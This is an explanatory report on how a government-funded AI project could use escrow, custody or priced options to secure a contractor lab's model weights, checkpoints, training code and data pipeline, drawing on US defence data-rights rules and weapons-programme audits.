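# Escrow and Government Custody of AI Model Weights and Training Code

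## Weights, code and data, and why a public project would want to hold them

Escrow and government custody can let a customer keep using a technology after its relationship with the company that built it ends. In escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of the technical material and hands it over only if an event named in the contract occurs. In government custody, the government holds the copy itself, even if it isn't yet allowed to use it. Both arrangements were developed for ordinary software and weapons systems. For AI, the material would be a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the code and data that produced them.

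A public project is an AI programme that one or more governments pay for and direct. Few governments could build a leading model with their own staff, so the project would probably hire a contractor lab, a private developer that builds or operates the model for it. Suppose that after three years the project's directors want to dismiss the lab. They can end the contract in a day, but they would lose the model too, because it sits on the lab's servers. The project's own staff have only ever sent the model queries, and only the lab's engineers know how they made it and how they would make the next one.

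The US Department of Defense (DoD) went through a mild version of this in 2026. It used AI company Anthropic's model, Claude, in several classified systems, including Maven, an intelligence platform that the software firm Palantir operates. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to rival models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, said the move was about 90% complete in September.

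*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was built into so many systems. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at more than a month. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying the replacement had no operational impact, though Palantir runs the platform in question and has an interest in calling the change painless.

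Nobody needed a copy of Claude for any of this, because competitors sold something close enough. Michael drew much the same lesson. He called sole reliance on one model a mistake, and his remedy was to buy several. Where buying several models works, a deposit of weights and code adds little. But it doesn't work when the project has paid for a model that nobody else sells, or when the project wants a successor (the lab or public team that takes over) to develop the existing model further instead of renting a different one. In those cases, someone other than the contractor lab has to hold the weights and code and know what to do with them.

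### The parts of a model

A language model in use consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with a user's text to compute a reply. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a paper from a US physics laboratory, gives the standard account of training, in which the weights are adjusted until the model's predictions match the example data well enough. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the model's predictions and their error, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error. A component called the optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly. Once the model has trained on trillions of tokens, the developer freezes the weights, loads them onto GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic)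 and starts answering queries.

Copying weights is no harder than copying any other very large file. But an engineer cannot tell from the weights how to make a better set, and needs the training code and the data pipeline to do that.

Training code means the programs, settings and scripts that a developer uses to train, fine-tune and test a model. It is rarely one program. Apertus, for example, is a family of models that two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre build openly. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen code repositories for the latest version, including a modified training framework, the tool that cuts text into tokens and several test suites, and mentions other special-purpose repositories.

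The data pipeline comprises the sources, filters, mixing rules and tools that turn raw data into training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one in unusual detail. The team at the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, assembled a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it, repeating higher-quality documents more often. A further stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team then trained the model on long documents and put it through several rounds of post-training, each with its own dataset. Someone who had the 9 trillion tokens but not the mixing rules would train a different model.

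Pipelines also depend on many artifacts from outside the developer's organization. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces 409 upstream artifacts behind one member of the Olmo 3 family, in chains up to eight steps long. That count is a minimum, because the method can follow only what earlier developers documented. The Olmo project publishes everything it can, whereas nobody outside a closed lab could compile an equivalent list for that lab's models.

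The last part is the checkpoint, a saved state of a training run. Developers save checkpoints because large runs fail often. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta run that used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and hit a failure every 2.8 hours. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, which are enough to run the model, while a full checkpoint also holds what is needed to resume training, including the optimizer's stored values. For each weight, the usual optimizer keeps a running average of recent error signals and another of their squares, which together set the size of the next change to the weight, plus a high-precision master copy of the weight.

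In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the storage needed for the common set-up. Each working weight takes 2 bytes, and the master copy and the two averages add 4 bytes each, so the full state takes 14 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would need 2 terabytes for the weights alone and 14 for a state from which training can resume. Maurya and colleagues found nearly the same ratio in practice, with 13 gigabytes of weights and 82 of optimizer state for a model of 7 billion weights. They add that a restart also needs smaller items, such as configuration files and random-number seeds. A lab could therefore hand over "the latest checkpoint" in good faith, but if it held only the weights, about six sevenths of the data a successor needed to resume training might be missing.

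### Four levels of use

What a holder can do depends on which of the weights, code and data it has. It may want only to keep a service running, or to keep improving the model for years.

| Level | What the holder does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Serves the model as it stands | The weights, the code that runs them, and GPUs to answer queries |
| Adapt | Changes the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, a short further training on chosen examples | The same, plus fine-tuning code, suitable examples and a modest training cluster |
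| Continue | Resumes the main training to add knowledge or skills | A full checkpoint, the training code, the data pipeline and a large cluster |
| Rebuild | Trains the model again from the start | The training code, the data pipeline and computing power for a whole run |

Most developers who publish their models release only what others need to run and adapt them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits 41 releases from 17 model families and classes 27 as open weights, with limited access to anything else, and 14 as reproducible. The auditors chose which releases to include, so the ratio is only a rough guide to published models overall.

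Material for continuing a run does exist in public. *SwaFlow* (2026) accompanies a research model with 386 full training states, the training code and the order in which the model met its data, and anyone can resume from any of those states. Apertus is the nearest thing to a public project at this level. Xu and colleagues took the models of version 1.0 and trained the smaller one on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more, which added images and audio to what had been a text model. The Swiss institutions held everything they needed. They had also built version 1.0 themselves, so their success shows that a public team can develop its own model and leaves open whether a stranger could pick up a private lab's. (A team that has only the final weights can train further too, by starting the optimizer's averages from zero. That is something short of resuming the original run.)

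Rebuilding is the exception because it requires no weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with public weights for 16 models, but for another 48 training runs only the recipes and test results are public. Anyone who wants those 48 models has to train them again. For a model with 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues give a figure of about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Leading models cost far more. That figure covers applying a recipe the team already had once, and excludes any research into changing it. A project that already holds the weights would still have good reason to want the recipe.

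### Possession, right and ability

Holding a copy, having legal permission to use it and being able to use it are separate, and a project can have any one without the others.

Possessing a model's weights does not necessarily let an agency use them. It might keep a lab's weights on disks in a vault, under a contract that forbids loading them, and own no machines that could run them. Even a copy running in the agency's own data centre may come with limits on its use. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that when the US government buys AI as a commercial product, the vendor's standard terms are the starting point, including restrictions on use. Those restrictions can be weak once the vendor has handed over a copy. A contributor to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that in practice enforcement depends on whatever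 technical controls the vendor can maintain after deployment. This concerns labs more than it concerns a public project, and is one reason labs may resist handing over a copy.

A familiar problem in defence contracting is that the government may hold rights to software it never received or cannot use. When the government pays for all of a piece of software's development, it gets unlimited rights in it, but the US Department of Defense's guidebook on intellectual property calls those rights "useless without delivery" if the contract did not require delivery (DoD, 2025). The guidebook lists as a misconception the belief that a programme which paid for something can automatically get the data later. The programme office also needs engineers who can work with the code. This lesson applies fairly readily to AI because it concerns how people write contracts. Whether a government would acquire such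 broad rights in a model that a lab developed largely with private money is a separate question.

Any rival lab has the ability to use the contractor's model but lacks a copy and a licence. With both, its engineers could probably run the model within days and fine-tune it soon after. Ability is the hardest of the three to write into a contract, because it takes more than machines. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which documents the training of a 120-billion-weight model, distinguishes the published weights and code from internal logs and session records, which show in finer detail than the code how the checkpoints were produced. A user who wants to repeat the work must also supply data, storage and computing power.

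### Escrow, custody and access

In escrow, a neutral agent holds the deposit. The beneficiary, here the public project, has a licence to use, change and share it that takes effect only on release. *Software Licensing and Maintenance Contracts*, from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), describes software escrow as protection for a customer whose supplier does not or cannot support the product, for instance after a takeover or bankruptcy. Firms already sell the same service for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises deposits of model weights and training data, but a seller's web page is not evidence that anyone has kept a large model going from such a deposit.

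Under custody, the government holds the copy from the day of delivery. Its legal right to use the copy still depends on the contract, which might allow use at once or require the government to keep the copy sealed until the lab defaults.

Access gives a government much less than either. A government body that tests a model on the lab's servers learns how the model behaves, perhaps including whether it is dangerous, but keeps only the answers. The lab can end the session or change the model afterwards. Customers are in the same position under many ordinary service contracts. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon's 2025 guidance on AI expects some programmes to buy AI as a service, and that a government which does so may be unable to do anything to the model directly. *Better Buying Power*, a 2014 leaflet from the Pentagon's data-rights team, made the general point about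 technical data and conventional software: "Mere access may not protect the Government's interests." The warning applies more strongly to AI models, because an engineer who has studied a drawing remembers some of it, while nobody can recover a model's weights, which can number a trillion, by asking it questions.

Some people want a public project's lab to deposit its weights, code and data with a neutral third party, others want the government to have its own working copy, and sceptics doubt that either arrangement would let the project replace the lab. They disagree about what the deposit must contain, whether anyone can verify it, whether a successor could use it to take over the work, whether it would be released in time, whether labs would consent and at what price, and whether anyone can keep a second copy secure.

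## The case for a deposit with a neutral third party

Software companies rarely give customers their source code, the version that programmers write and can read. They supply object code, a translation into machine instructions that a computer can run but engineers cannot easily repair or extend. According to a guide to escrow under UK law by the law firm Pinsent Masons, withholding the source code makes unauthorised copying harder. It also sends customers back to the developer for fixes and upgrades, which often bring in more money than the licence did. The customer therefore depends on a supplier that may go bankrupt, change hands or stop supporting the product.

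DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing* (2013), training material for US military software buyers, describes the third party that holds source code in escrow as an "insurance policy" for both sides. The publisher keeps control of its intellectual property, and the government can still maintain and upgrade the software if the publisher no longer can.

The economic argument for escrow is that the two sides can value the same material very differently. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) points out that some data rights may have little value to the government early in a programme and great value to their owner. The difference would be very large for a frontier lab, whose training code is part of what separates it from competitors. A government that wanted its own copy on the first day would have to pay for the risk that the copy reached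 a competitor. Under escrow, the lab gives up its secrets only if a release condition occurs, and it can prevent most of those conditions by meeting its obligations, so it should accept a lower price. The project loses little by waiting, because it is unlikely to replace the lab in the first year.

Weights are only partly like object code. People can't read either, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. The larger difference is that ordinary software customers already run the object code on their own machines and can keep running it while they look for someone to take over maintenance. A public project can't do this if its model is on the lab's servers, so its deposit has to contain the whole working model as well as the means of improving it.

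### The agreement step by step

The Louisiana Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) reviewed a software licence for the state police's Video Gaming Division, and its meeting papers included a standard escrow agreement. The agreement listed IGT, the supplier, as the depositor and Iron Mountain, a storage company, as the escrow agent, and left the beneficiary's name blank. It supplements the main contract between supplier and customer, which specifies what the supplier must deposit and when.

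The supplier makes the first deposit, describes its contents in writing and includes any keys needed to decrypt it. The standard terms of NCC, a British escrow firm, allow 30 days for this, according to Pinsent Masons. Buyers can set stricter terms. VITA's *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025) tells Virginia agencies to obtain the signed escrow agreement before they sign the main contract. In the process DoD ESI sets out, the deposit is tested and repaired first, and the department pays the licence fee only once the publisher has complied. A public project could adopt the same payment term, which would give the lab a reason to deposit something that works.

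The supplier is also responsible for keeping the deposit current. Under the Louisiana agreement, Iron Mountain has no duty to remind the supplier that an update is due, or to warn the customer that one is missing, unless one of them orders a tracking service, so the customer must otherwise check for itself. If the customer agreed to pay the fees, it owes them whether or not the supplier deposits anything. A project that didn't check could pay for three years to store the first version of a model that the lab had long since replaced.

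The agent's other duties are narrow. Iron Mountain looks over each deposit on arrival, compares it with the supplier's description and reports any mismatch to the supplier. It then keeps the material in a physical or electronic vault, protects its confidentiality with at least reasonable care, and follows the agreed procedure if the customer asks for a release. It takes no responsibility for whether the deposit is complete or functional, beyond any optional tests the customer orders. If it has to move the material, it uses an overnight carrier such as Federal Express and accepts no liability for loss in transit. Those terms may be adequate for a gaming regulator's source code, but a lab is unlikely to accept them for its model weights, and a government shouldn't either.

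Escrow of ordinary software is cheap. The DoD ESI template lists a price of $2,500, another of $1,700 per deposit, and an annual fee of $1,700 per deposit, and leaves a fourth price blank. If the first two are one-off charges, keeping one deposit for five years costs $12,700. VITA gives a range of about $1,000 to $2,000 a year but warns that the price could fall outside it. These prices are for storing source code. An agent holding a frontier model would have to guard it against foreign intelligence services and would need many GPUs to test it, so the cost would almost certainly be many times higher.

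Opinions differ on who should pay for escrow. Pinsent Masons finds that the customer most commonly pays. VITA's guidance expects the agency to pay in most cases and considers the money well spent, although its model clause charges the supplier. VITA's procurement manual favors payment by the customer because a bankrupt supplier may let the escrow fees lapse just when the customer needs the deposit. The Louisiana agreement reduces that risk by letting any party cover a missed payment within 30 days of a warning. For a public project, the fee would be small compared with the cost of the model, and the customer would avoid the risk of the supplier missing payments by paying it.

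On release, the customer receives the deposit and a licence to use it. DoD ESI's sample licence is perpetual and lets the customer modify the code, but only to support and maintain the software for uses the customer had already contracted for. The customer may share the code internally and with affiliates but cannot transfer the licence. Virginia's more generous version is irrevocable and lets the state show the code to an outside support vendor.

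Neither licence was written with a successor lab in mind. The Pentagon's sample would probably bar a project from passing the code to a rival developer. Virginia's wording would allow a rival in as a support vendor, but the original lab's lawyers could argue that training the next model goes well beyond support. A public project would need a licence that expressly lets any successor run, adapt, continue training and rebuild the model.

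If no release condition occurs before the agreement ends, the supplier keeps its secrets. The Louisiana agreement renews automatically each year. The customer can end it with 60 days' notice, and so can Iron Mountain after the first year, but the supplier can't end it alone. If Iron Mountain withdraws, it forwards the deposit to another agent only on written instructions from both supplier and customer. Without those instructions, it waits 60 days, then returns any physical material to the supplier and erases the electronic files. A lab in a dispute with its project could therefore get rid of the deposit at that point by withholding its instructions. The project's lawyers could close this gap by giving the beneficiary the right to name the new agent.

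### Who recommends escrow, and for what

The Department of Defense guidebook describes data escrow accounts as agreements to leave data with a third party until a set time, perhaps ten years, or until an event such as the owner going out of business. It leaves open who pays for the service. It suggests that contractors may find escrow useful in negotiations because it can ease the government's worry about parts that manufacturers stop making. AI labs similarly retire old models regularly, and a deposit would let them do so without cutting off government systems that depend on those models.

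The guidebook also says that officials considering escrow should ask how likely a programme is to need a piece of data, and what would happen if it needed the data and didn't have it. If the need is unlikely but going without the data would be catastrophic, they should consider an escrow account or a priced option, which is a right to buy the data later on terms fixed now. Either spares the programme from paying for delivery up front. For definite needs with known dates, the guidebook recommends ordering the data when the government awards the contract.

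For a public project, the choice under this rule depends on the project's plans. Escrow fits if the directors expect to keep the same lab for a decade and fear only a collapse or a serious breach. If they plan to hold a new competition every three years, they already know they'll need the material and roughly when, so the guidebook's reasoning favours ordering a copy.

A newer manual, the Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025), ranks escrow second among four ways to obtain data later in a programme, behind priced options and ahead of two forms of delayed ordering and delivery. It advises managers to consider escrow early, as part of planning how to keep a system in service. The department's procurement rules are less favourable to escrow. *227.7203-2 Acquisition of other than commercial computer software* lists it as one of several alternatives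 to delivery of privately developed source code. The accompanying guidance, *PGI 227.7203-2 Acquisition of other than commercial computer software*, calls escrow "not preferable in all cases" but says it may be useful where delivery or access is not feasible or cost-effective. Together, these documents support escrow as a fallback for a government that cannot get its own copy or cannot justify the price.

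Virginia favors escrow more strongly. It tells agencies in its manual that escrow offers "significant protection" and that they should expect suppliers to object. Its guidance recommends escrow for software that an agency relies on and could not replace quickly or cheaply, but not for off-the-shelf packages. It also warns that large, reputable suppliers can fail. DoD ESI instead asks buyers to weigh the publisher's age, profits and credit rating alongside the importance of the software. Either approach would strongly support escrow for a model built for one public project, because the model would be custom-made, critical and used nowhere else.

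Bank regulators have a related concern, because a bank that loses a key technology supplier may be unable to serve its customers. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit", for instance after a supplier becomes insolvent. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* tells firms to "actively consider" temporary measures, including escrow, that would let them keep using a technology for a transitional period. The PRA has no preferred form of exit and accepts that such measures may not be suitable in the long term. Applied to AI, this reasoning supports escrow as a way for a project to keep running its old model while it finds a new one.

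An agreement from ICANN (2011), the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain-name system, requires a company running a domain registry to deposit its registration data periodically with an escrow agent. The data record who has registered which names, and another competent operator could read them without knowing how the first one worked. A model's training code is much harder for an outsider to understand and use. The example shows that a body acting in the public interest can make regular deposits compulsory, but it offers little guidance on what a successor lab could do with a deposit.

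### Hosted software and AI models

Escrow firms have already adapted to software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the supplier's computers, so customers hold no copy. Source code alone may not restore such an application, because the customer also needs its data, passwords and operating environment. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* provides for scheduled uploads of the complete source code. The supplier must also report changes to the passwords and encryption keys for the deposit and the database, and to the hardware and tools needed to recompile the product.

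Escrow London's list also includes the names and contact details of the people who know how the product works. This is sensible, since files alone may not be enough. Contacts would matter even more for a frontier model, where a successor might want to speak to the engineers who ran the training before it worked on the code. But a contact list doesn't oblige them to help, and they may still work for the lab that the project has just dismissed.

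An AI deposit with Codekeeper can include model weights, training data, training scripts, deployment settings, prompts, agent definitions, and the workflows that connect the model to other systems. The company offers to copy changes automatically every day because, it says, manual deposits go out of date too quickly. At its highest level of service, engineers try to rebuild and run the system from the deposit. Codekeeper says it aims to let a qualified team restore the full service from the deposit without the original vendor.

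The offer seems to be aimed mainly at businesses that have built products on someone else's model. Codekeeper's list does not explicitly include a full checkpoint, with the optimizer's stored values, so a customer that accepted it unchanged might be able to run and adapt a model but not resume its training. The company notes that the base model typically remains the provider's property and that the customer receives only a right to maintain and operate its system, a narrower right than a public project would want.

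A frontier lab is likely to have training data licensed from third parties, and Codekeeper warns that such data may come with restrictions on deposit. The lab may also rely on outside software that it has no right to hand over. Defense One's *Protecting emerging and existing technology investments with escrow* (2020) urged defence contractors as well as the Pentagon to use escrow, and contractors can be customers too. A careful project might ask its lab to set up escrow with the lab's own critical suppliers, though each agreement would add another depositor and another set of updates to watch.

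### What has to go right

Ordinary insurance pays money that the policyholder can spend on whatever it needs, while escrow provides only files. If those files turn out to be useless, the escrow agent bears little of the loss. Iron Mountain's terms, for example, limit its liability and include a waiver of consequential damages. The value of escrow therefore depends on a complete deposit, a prompt release and a capable successor.

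VITA's model clause requires documentation complete enough for the agency to maintain and enhance the software without help from the supplier or anyone else. For a frontier model, that means a current full checkpoint, the training code and the data pipeline, with enough explanation for outsiders to use them.

Prompt release depends first on whether the contract covers the event that occurs. DoD ESI's sample releases the code only after the customer has ended the contract for a listed cause, such as insolvency or a material breach. A project that switched labs only because it preferred another one would not receive it. The successor also needs engineers and computing power, which escrow agents don't supply.

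A deposit works as intended only if it is complete, it is released in time, and a successor is able to use it. Suppose a project's advisers give each condition an 80% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 50% each, it falls to one in eight. These percentages are invented, but a project could substitute its own estimates and multiply the result by the loss it hopes to avoid. That would give it a rough idea of what the deposit is worth in the event of a break with the lab.

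The three conditions are probably linked, because each depends partly on how the lab behaves. If they tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that all of them hold, and the project would do better to estimate that chance separately for a dismissal and for a bankruptcy. A lab that expects dismissal has reasons to delay updates, contest the release and keep its engineers from helping, all at the same time. A bankrupt lab has less reason to obstruct, and its engineers will be looking for work. The case for escrow is therefore stronger when the lab collapses than when a solvent lab fights to keep the contract.

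## The case for a government's own working copy

Supporters of government custody start from the case of a solvent lab that fights to keep its contract. If the project has only a right to receive the model later, it needs other people to act when relations with the lab are at their worst. If it already has a current copy on its own machines, it needs nothing from the lab at that point. A lab that believes the project has no right to use the copy has to go to court, and the model will probably keep running during the case.

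The Department of Defense guidebook on intellectual property supports this argument. It says the department cannot force an owner to perform a contract if the owner decides to breach it. The US has a well-established procedure for challenging a contractor's claims about data rights. But a footnote in the guidebook records no precedent for the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the federal government, ordering a contractor to deliver technical data or software under a defence contract.

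The lack of precedent doesn't prove that a court would refuse to order delivery. Perhaps most contractors delivered, or officials settled before judgment. Still, a project that relied on such an order would be asking for the first one, and it would have no model while it waited. Damages would be a poor substitute, since money can pay for a new training run only if someone knows how to do it.

The footnote is a smaller problem for escrow than for a bare promise of future delivery. An escrow agent already has the material and gains nothing by keeping it, so the dispute is only about whether a release condition occurred. But the agent has only what the lab last sent. Government custody also depends on the lab's updates, but a project that uses its copy every day will soon notice when a new version fails to arrive or won't run. This is arguably a better reason for custody than the legal one,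 though it applies only if the government uses its copy rather than locking it in a vault.

### Four ways to order a copy

The guidebook lists four tools besides escrow for obtaining technical data and software. The simplest is regular ordering, in which the contract names each item the contractor must deliver and its due date. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) describes how officials are supposed to draw up that list. At least six months before inviting bids, the programme manager asks engineers, trainers, contracting staff and others what data they will need. For programmes worth more than $5 million, a review board checks the answers. Bidders then state which items they would deliver with less than unlimited rights, and officials weigh those restrictions when choosing a winner.

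A public project could follow the same steps with little change. It would list the same material as a complete escrow deposit and require a new delivery with each new version of the model.

Deferred delivery suits a government that knows what it needs but doesn't want it yet. The contract has to specify the items. Under *227.7103-8 Deferred delivery and deferred ordering of technical data*, part of the Defense Department's procurement rules (DFARS), the contracting officer can then call for them until two years after the contract terminates or the government accepts everything due under it other than data and software, whichever is later.

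Deferred ordering covers unforeseen needs by letting the government order data it never listed, for up to three years after the same point. The government pays only for converting the data into the required form, copying it and delivering it. In return, it can order only data that the contractor or its subcontractors generated in performing the contract. The guidebook stresses that this excludes data the contractor used in the work but generated elsewhere, and recommends deferred ordering only as a backstop.

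Both deadlines fit AI poorly. They are counted partly from the acceptance of items other than data and software, and a contract for a model might include no such items. Subcontractors also have their own, earlier deadlines. If a firm that writes training examples for the lab finishes in January 2027 and the main contract runs until January 2031, the firm's duty to supply data under deferred ordering would end in January 2030, a year before the lab's contract does. A public project would do better to write calendar dates into its contract and apply them to every supplier.

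A priced option gives the government the right to buy later on terms fixed now, and its cost depends heavily on how soon the government can use it. If the government can use the option immediately to bring in a competitor, the owner can't predict its future revenue and may charge more than it would for regular ordering. The guidebook suggests that an option the government can use only after some years may suit both sides better, because the owner has longer to earn a return before it faces competition.

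The guidebook also describes an approach that suits AI particularly well, in which the government orders the data early, tests whether a third party could use it, and holds an option on the wider rights it would need to bring one in. A public project could receive each full checkpoint with permission to run and test it, and pay for the right to give it to a successor only if it decided to change labs. Until then, the lab's secrets would stay out of competitors' hands. Because the project would already have the copy, it could exercise the option with a payment and a notice, and the lab would have no delivery to obstruct.

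Anyone drafting such a contract should check the current rules. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* reports that on November 21, 2025, the Pentagon replaced its 1993 manual on buying data. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Cadre* page describes an ongoing effort to revise the intellectual-property rules in DFARS, which contain the two- and three-year limits.

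Those rules may not apply at all. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Trope, Anthropic's was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of contract outside the usual procurement rules. The guidebook explains that DFARS terms do not automatically apply to such agreements. The two sides can choose to include them, but the government has deferred ordering only if it asks for it and the agreement provides it.

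### What the government could order after fine-tuning

Suppose a lab trains a trillion-weight base model with its own money. A government then pays the lab to fine-tune the model on tax law, under a contract that includes the deferred ordering clause. Two years later, the government wants to move the work to another lab and orders everything the clause allows.

| Material | How it relates to the contract | Can the government order it? |
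|---|---|---|
| Tax examples and scripts written for the project | Generated under it | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights, if training changed the whole model | Generated under it from a private base | Probably, though the lab may contest it |
| An adapter, if training left the base unchanged | Generated under it | Yes, but it can't run without the base |
| The base model's weights | Used in it | No |
| The base model's full checkpoint, training code and data pipeline | Used in it | No |

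The two middle rows depend on how the lab fine-tunes the model. In full fine-tuning, the lab adjusts weights throughout the model and saves a new set. The government has a good argument that it can order the new set because the lab made it under the contract, even though privately funded training produced almost all of the model's capabilities. But many developers instead freeze the base model and train an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights that changes the base model's output. An adapter with a billion weights at 2 bytes each would take up 2 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the base. The government could order the adapter but would not have the base model needed to use it.

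A lab that chose adapters for ordinary reasons, such as cost, could still leave its customer with almost nothing to order. Even in the better case, the government could run the model and perhaps fine-tune it again, but it would not have the material to resume the original training or rebuild the model. Deferred ordering is therefore of little use to a public project that starts from a private model. It would be much more valuable if the project paid for the whole training run, because the lab would then generate the checkpoints under the contract, though its existing training code would still fall outside the clause.

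A project that wants the base model has to name it in the original contract, under regular ordering, deferred delivery or a priced option.

### Who may receive the copy

Even a government that has a copy may not be free to give it to a successor. In US defence contracts, the default licence depends mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, it gets unlimited rights and could give the material to any lab. It usually gets government-purpose rights if it shared the cost with the contractor. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, these rights let the government share material freely within government, and outside it for government purposes. A successor hired to continue the public project could receive the model on those terms, but it couldn't build the model into its own commercial products.

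Restricted rights are usually the minimum a government receives in software developed at private expense. They permit disclosure outside government only for narrow purposes, which do not include training a competitor's next model. A government with only these rights could keep using its copy but would struggle to replace the lab that made the model.

The funding test is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. Engineers can trace who paid for each component of a machine, but after full fine-tuning, each weight may reflect both the lab's private training and the work the government bought, and nobody can separate the two. The nearest guidance concerns data. *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights*, published in the legal news service Law360, suggests that the Pentagon could push for greater rights in a commercial dataset that the contractor modifies while performing a contract.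 A government might make the same argument about modified weights, but it would be extending a rule that wasn't written for them.

It isn't clear which rules cover weights. The Inspector General's definition of computer software includes source code, algorithms and formulas but excludes databases. Training code is clearly software, and a collection of training documents looks like a database. Weights are stored numbers, like the contents of a database, but they determine what the program does, as code does. The contract can avoid the question by naming the weights and stating who may receive them.

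A licence can also limit how long the permission lasts. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) discusses licences that cover a set period or amount of use, instead of the department's customary perpetual licence. These could make a copy more affordable when neither side knows what it will be worth. For a public project, the risk is that the licence expires while the successor is still building on the model, and the original lab can then charge whatever it wants.

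### Evidence from weapons programmes

The Pentagon came to want more data after long experience without it. In *Weapons Acquisition* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified seven Army and Air Force systems whose support plans had run into trouble because the services lacked data rights. In at least three cases, the service later asked the manufacturer for the data, but the manufacturer wouldn't provide it or it cost too much.

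The Air Force bought the C-17 transport aircraft without the rights it needed to maintain the planes at its own depots, because it didn't expect to do that work. When it changed its mind in 2001, the main contractor couldn't supply the rights because it had never obtained them from its own suppliers. The maker of the navigation unit was still refusing to hand over repair data in April 2006. A lab that depends on licensed datasets or another company's software could likewise lack the rights a public project needs, even if the lab were willing to help.

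The Air Force gave up some data rights for the F-22 fighter to save money, then found that it needed them and had to negotiate for them component by component. It had bought the C-130J transport as a commercial item, which generally gives the buyer only the data the seller provides to the public. When the Air Force asked to buy more data in 2005, the manufacturer declined. The Air Force then planned about 90 partnerships with suppliers to cover some 300 components. The C-130J purchase is probably the closest match to current AI purchases, since governments usually buy access to models on commercial terms too.

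In the 1990s, the Army bought a small number of armoured Humvees without the data that another manufacturer would need to build them. As roadside bombs spread in Iraq, its requirement grew from 1,407 vehicles in August 2003 to 8,105 in September 2004. According to Army officials, the manufacturer refused to sell the data, and the Army couldn't quickly bring in other suppliers.

The M4 carbine shows that a small share of private funding can block competition. The M4 shares 80% of its parts with the older M16 rifle, but the developer paid for the other 20%, so the Army lacked the rights to put later purchases out to bid. The Army estimated that an M4 cost about twice as much as an M16. With a fine-tuned model, private money usually pays for nearly everything, and the government pays for only a small addition.

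The Air Force had a contract for its AWACS radar aircraft that could have let it order drawings for spare parts. The contractor didn't always deliver them, because the two sides were unsure what rights the Air Force had. The Air Force then bought engine covers from the original supplier without competition, although the Pentagon's contract managers considered the price unreasonable. Of the seven cases, this one is the most relevant to the argument for custody, because the government had some right to ask for the drawings and still didn't always get them.

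GAO did not examine why officials made the original decisions, and some may have been sensible at the time. A programme that buys all the data will pay for much that it never uses. The cases show that a government's bargaining position can collapse once it depends on a product, but not that buying the data at the start would have been worth the price in every case.

Nineteen years later, GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found similar problems in five systems, all of which depended on a single supplier for at least some maintenance. The auditors had chosen systems with known data problems, so their sample can't show how common such problems are. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, which GAO cites, is a better guide to that. Half the programmes that responded lacked data or rights in ways that hindered competition or the government's own maintenance, and most said they had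 been unable to overcome the barriers.

The Stryker armoured vehicle appears in both audits. Some time before 2006, with the competition for the vehicle already over, the Army asked to buy its data package and the manufacturer refused. In 2024, still without full rights to the base vehicle, the Army gave the manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million, without competition. Nobody knows how much a competitor would have saved. But when the Army held a competition to add a new gun system to the vehicle, it gave better ratings to bidders who offered more data rights, and it received a complete data package for the gun system.

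The F/A-18 programme reached a compromise when it bought its last aircraft. For some of the data, the manufacturer gets the first chance to do work on new parts or critical safety items, and the government can give the data to someone else if the manufacturer refuses. A lab might accept similar terms that gave it the first chance to carry out each upgrade. But a project that wants to be able to dismiss the lab for poor work would need an exception for that case.

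Having a copy isn't enough if the copy is old, as the F-35 programme shows. An official told GAO that the data the programme receives for review are often out of date, because the contractor delivers fixed copies from systems that keep changing. To see current data, the programme pays for access to the contractor's systems, which makes it dependent on the contractor again. Frontier models change faster than fighter aircraft, so a government that received a checkpoint once a year could have a working copy of a model that the lab had already abandoned.

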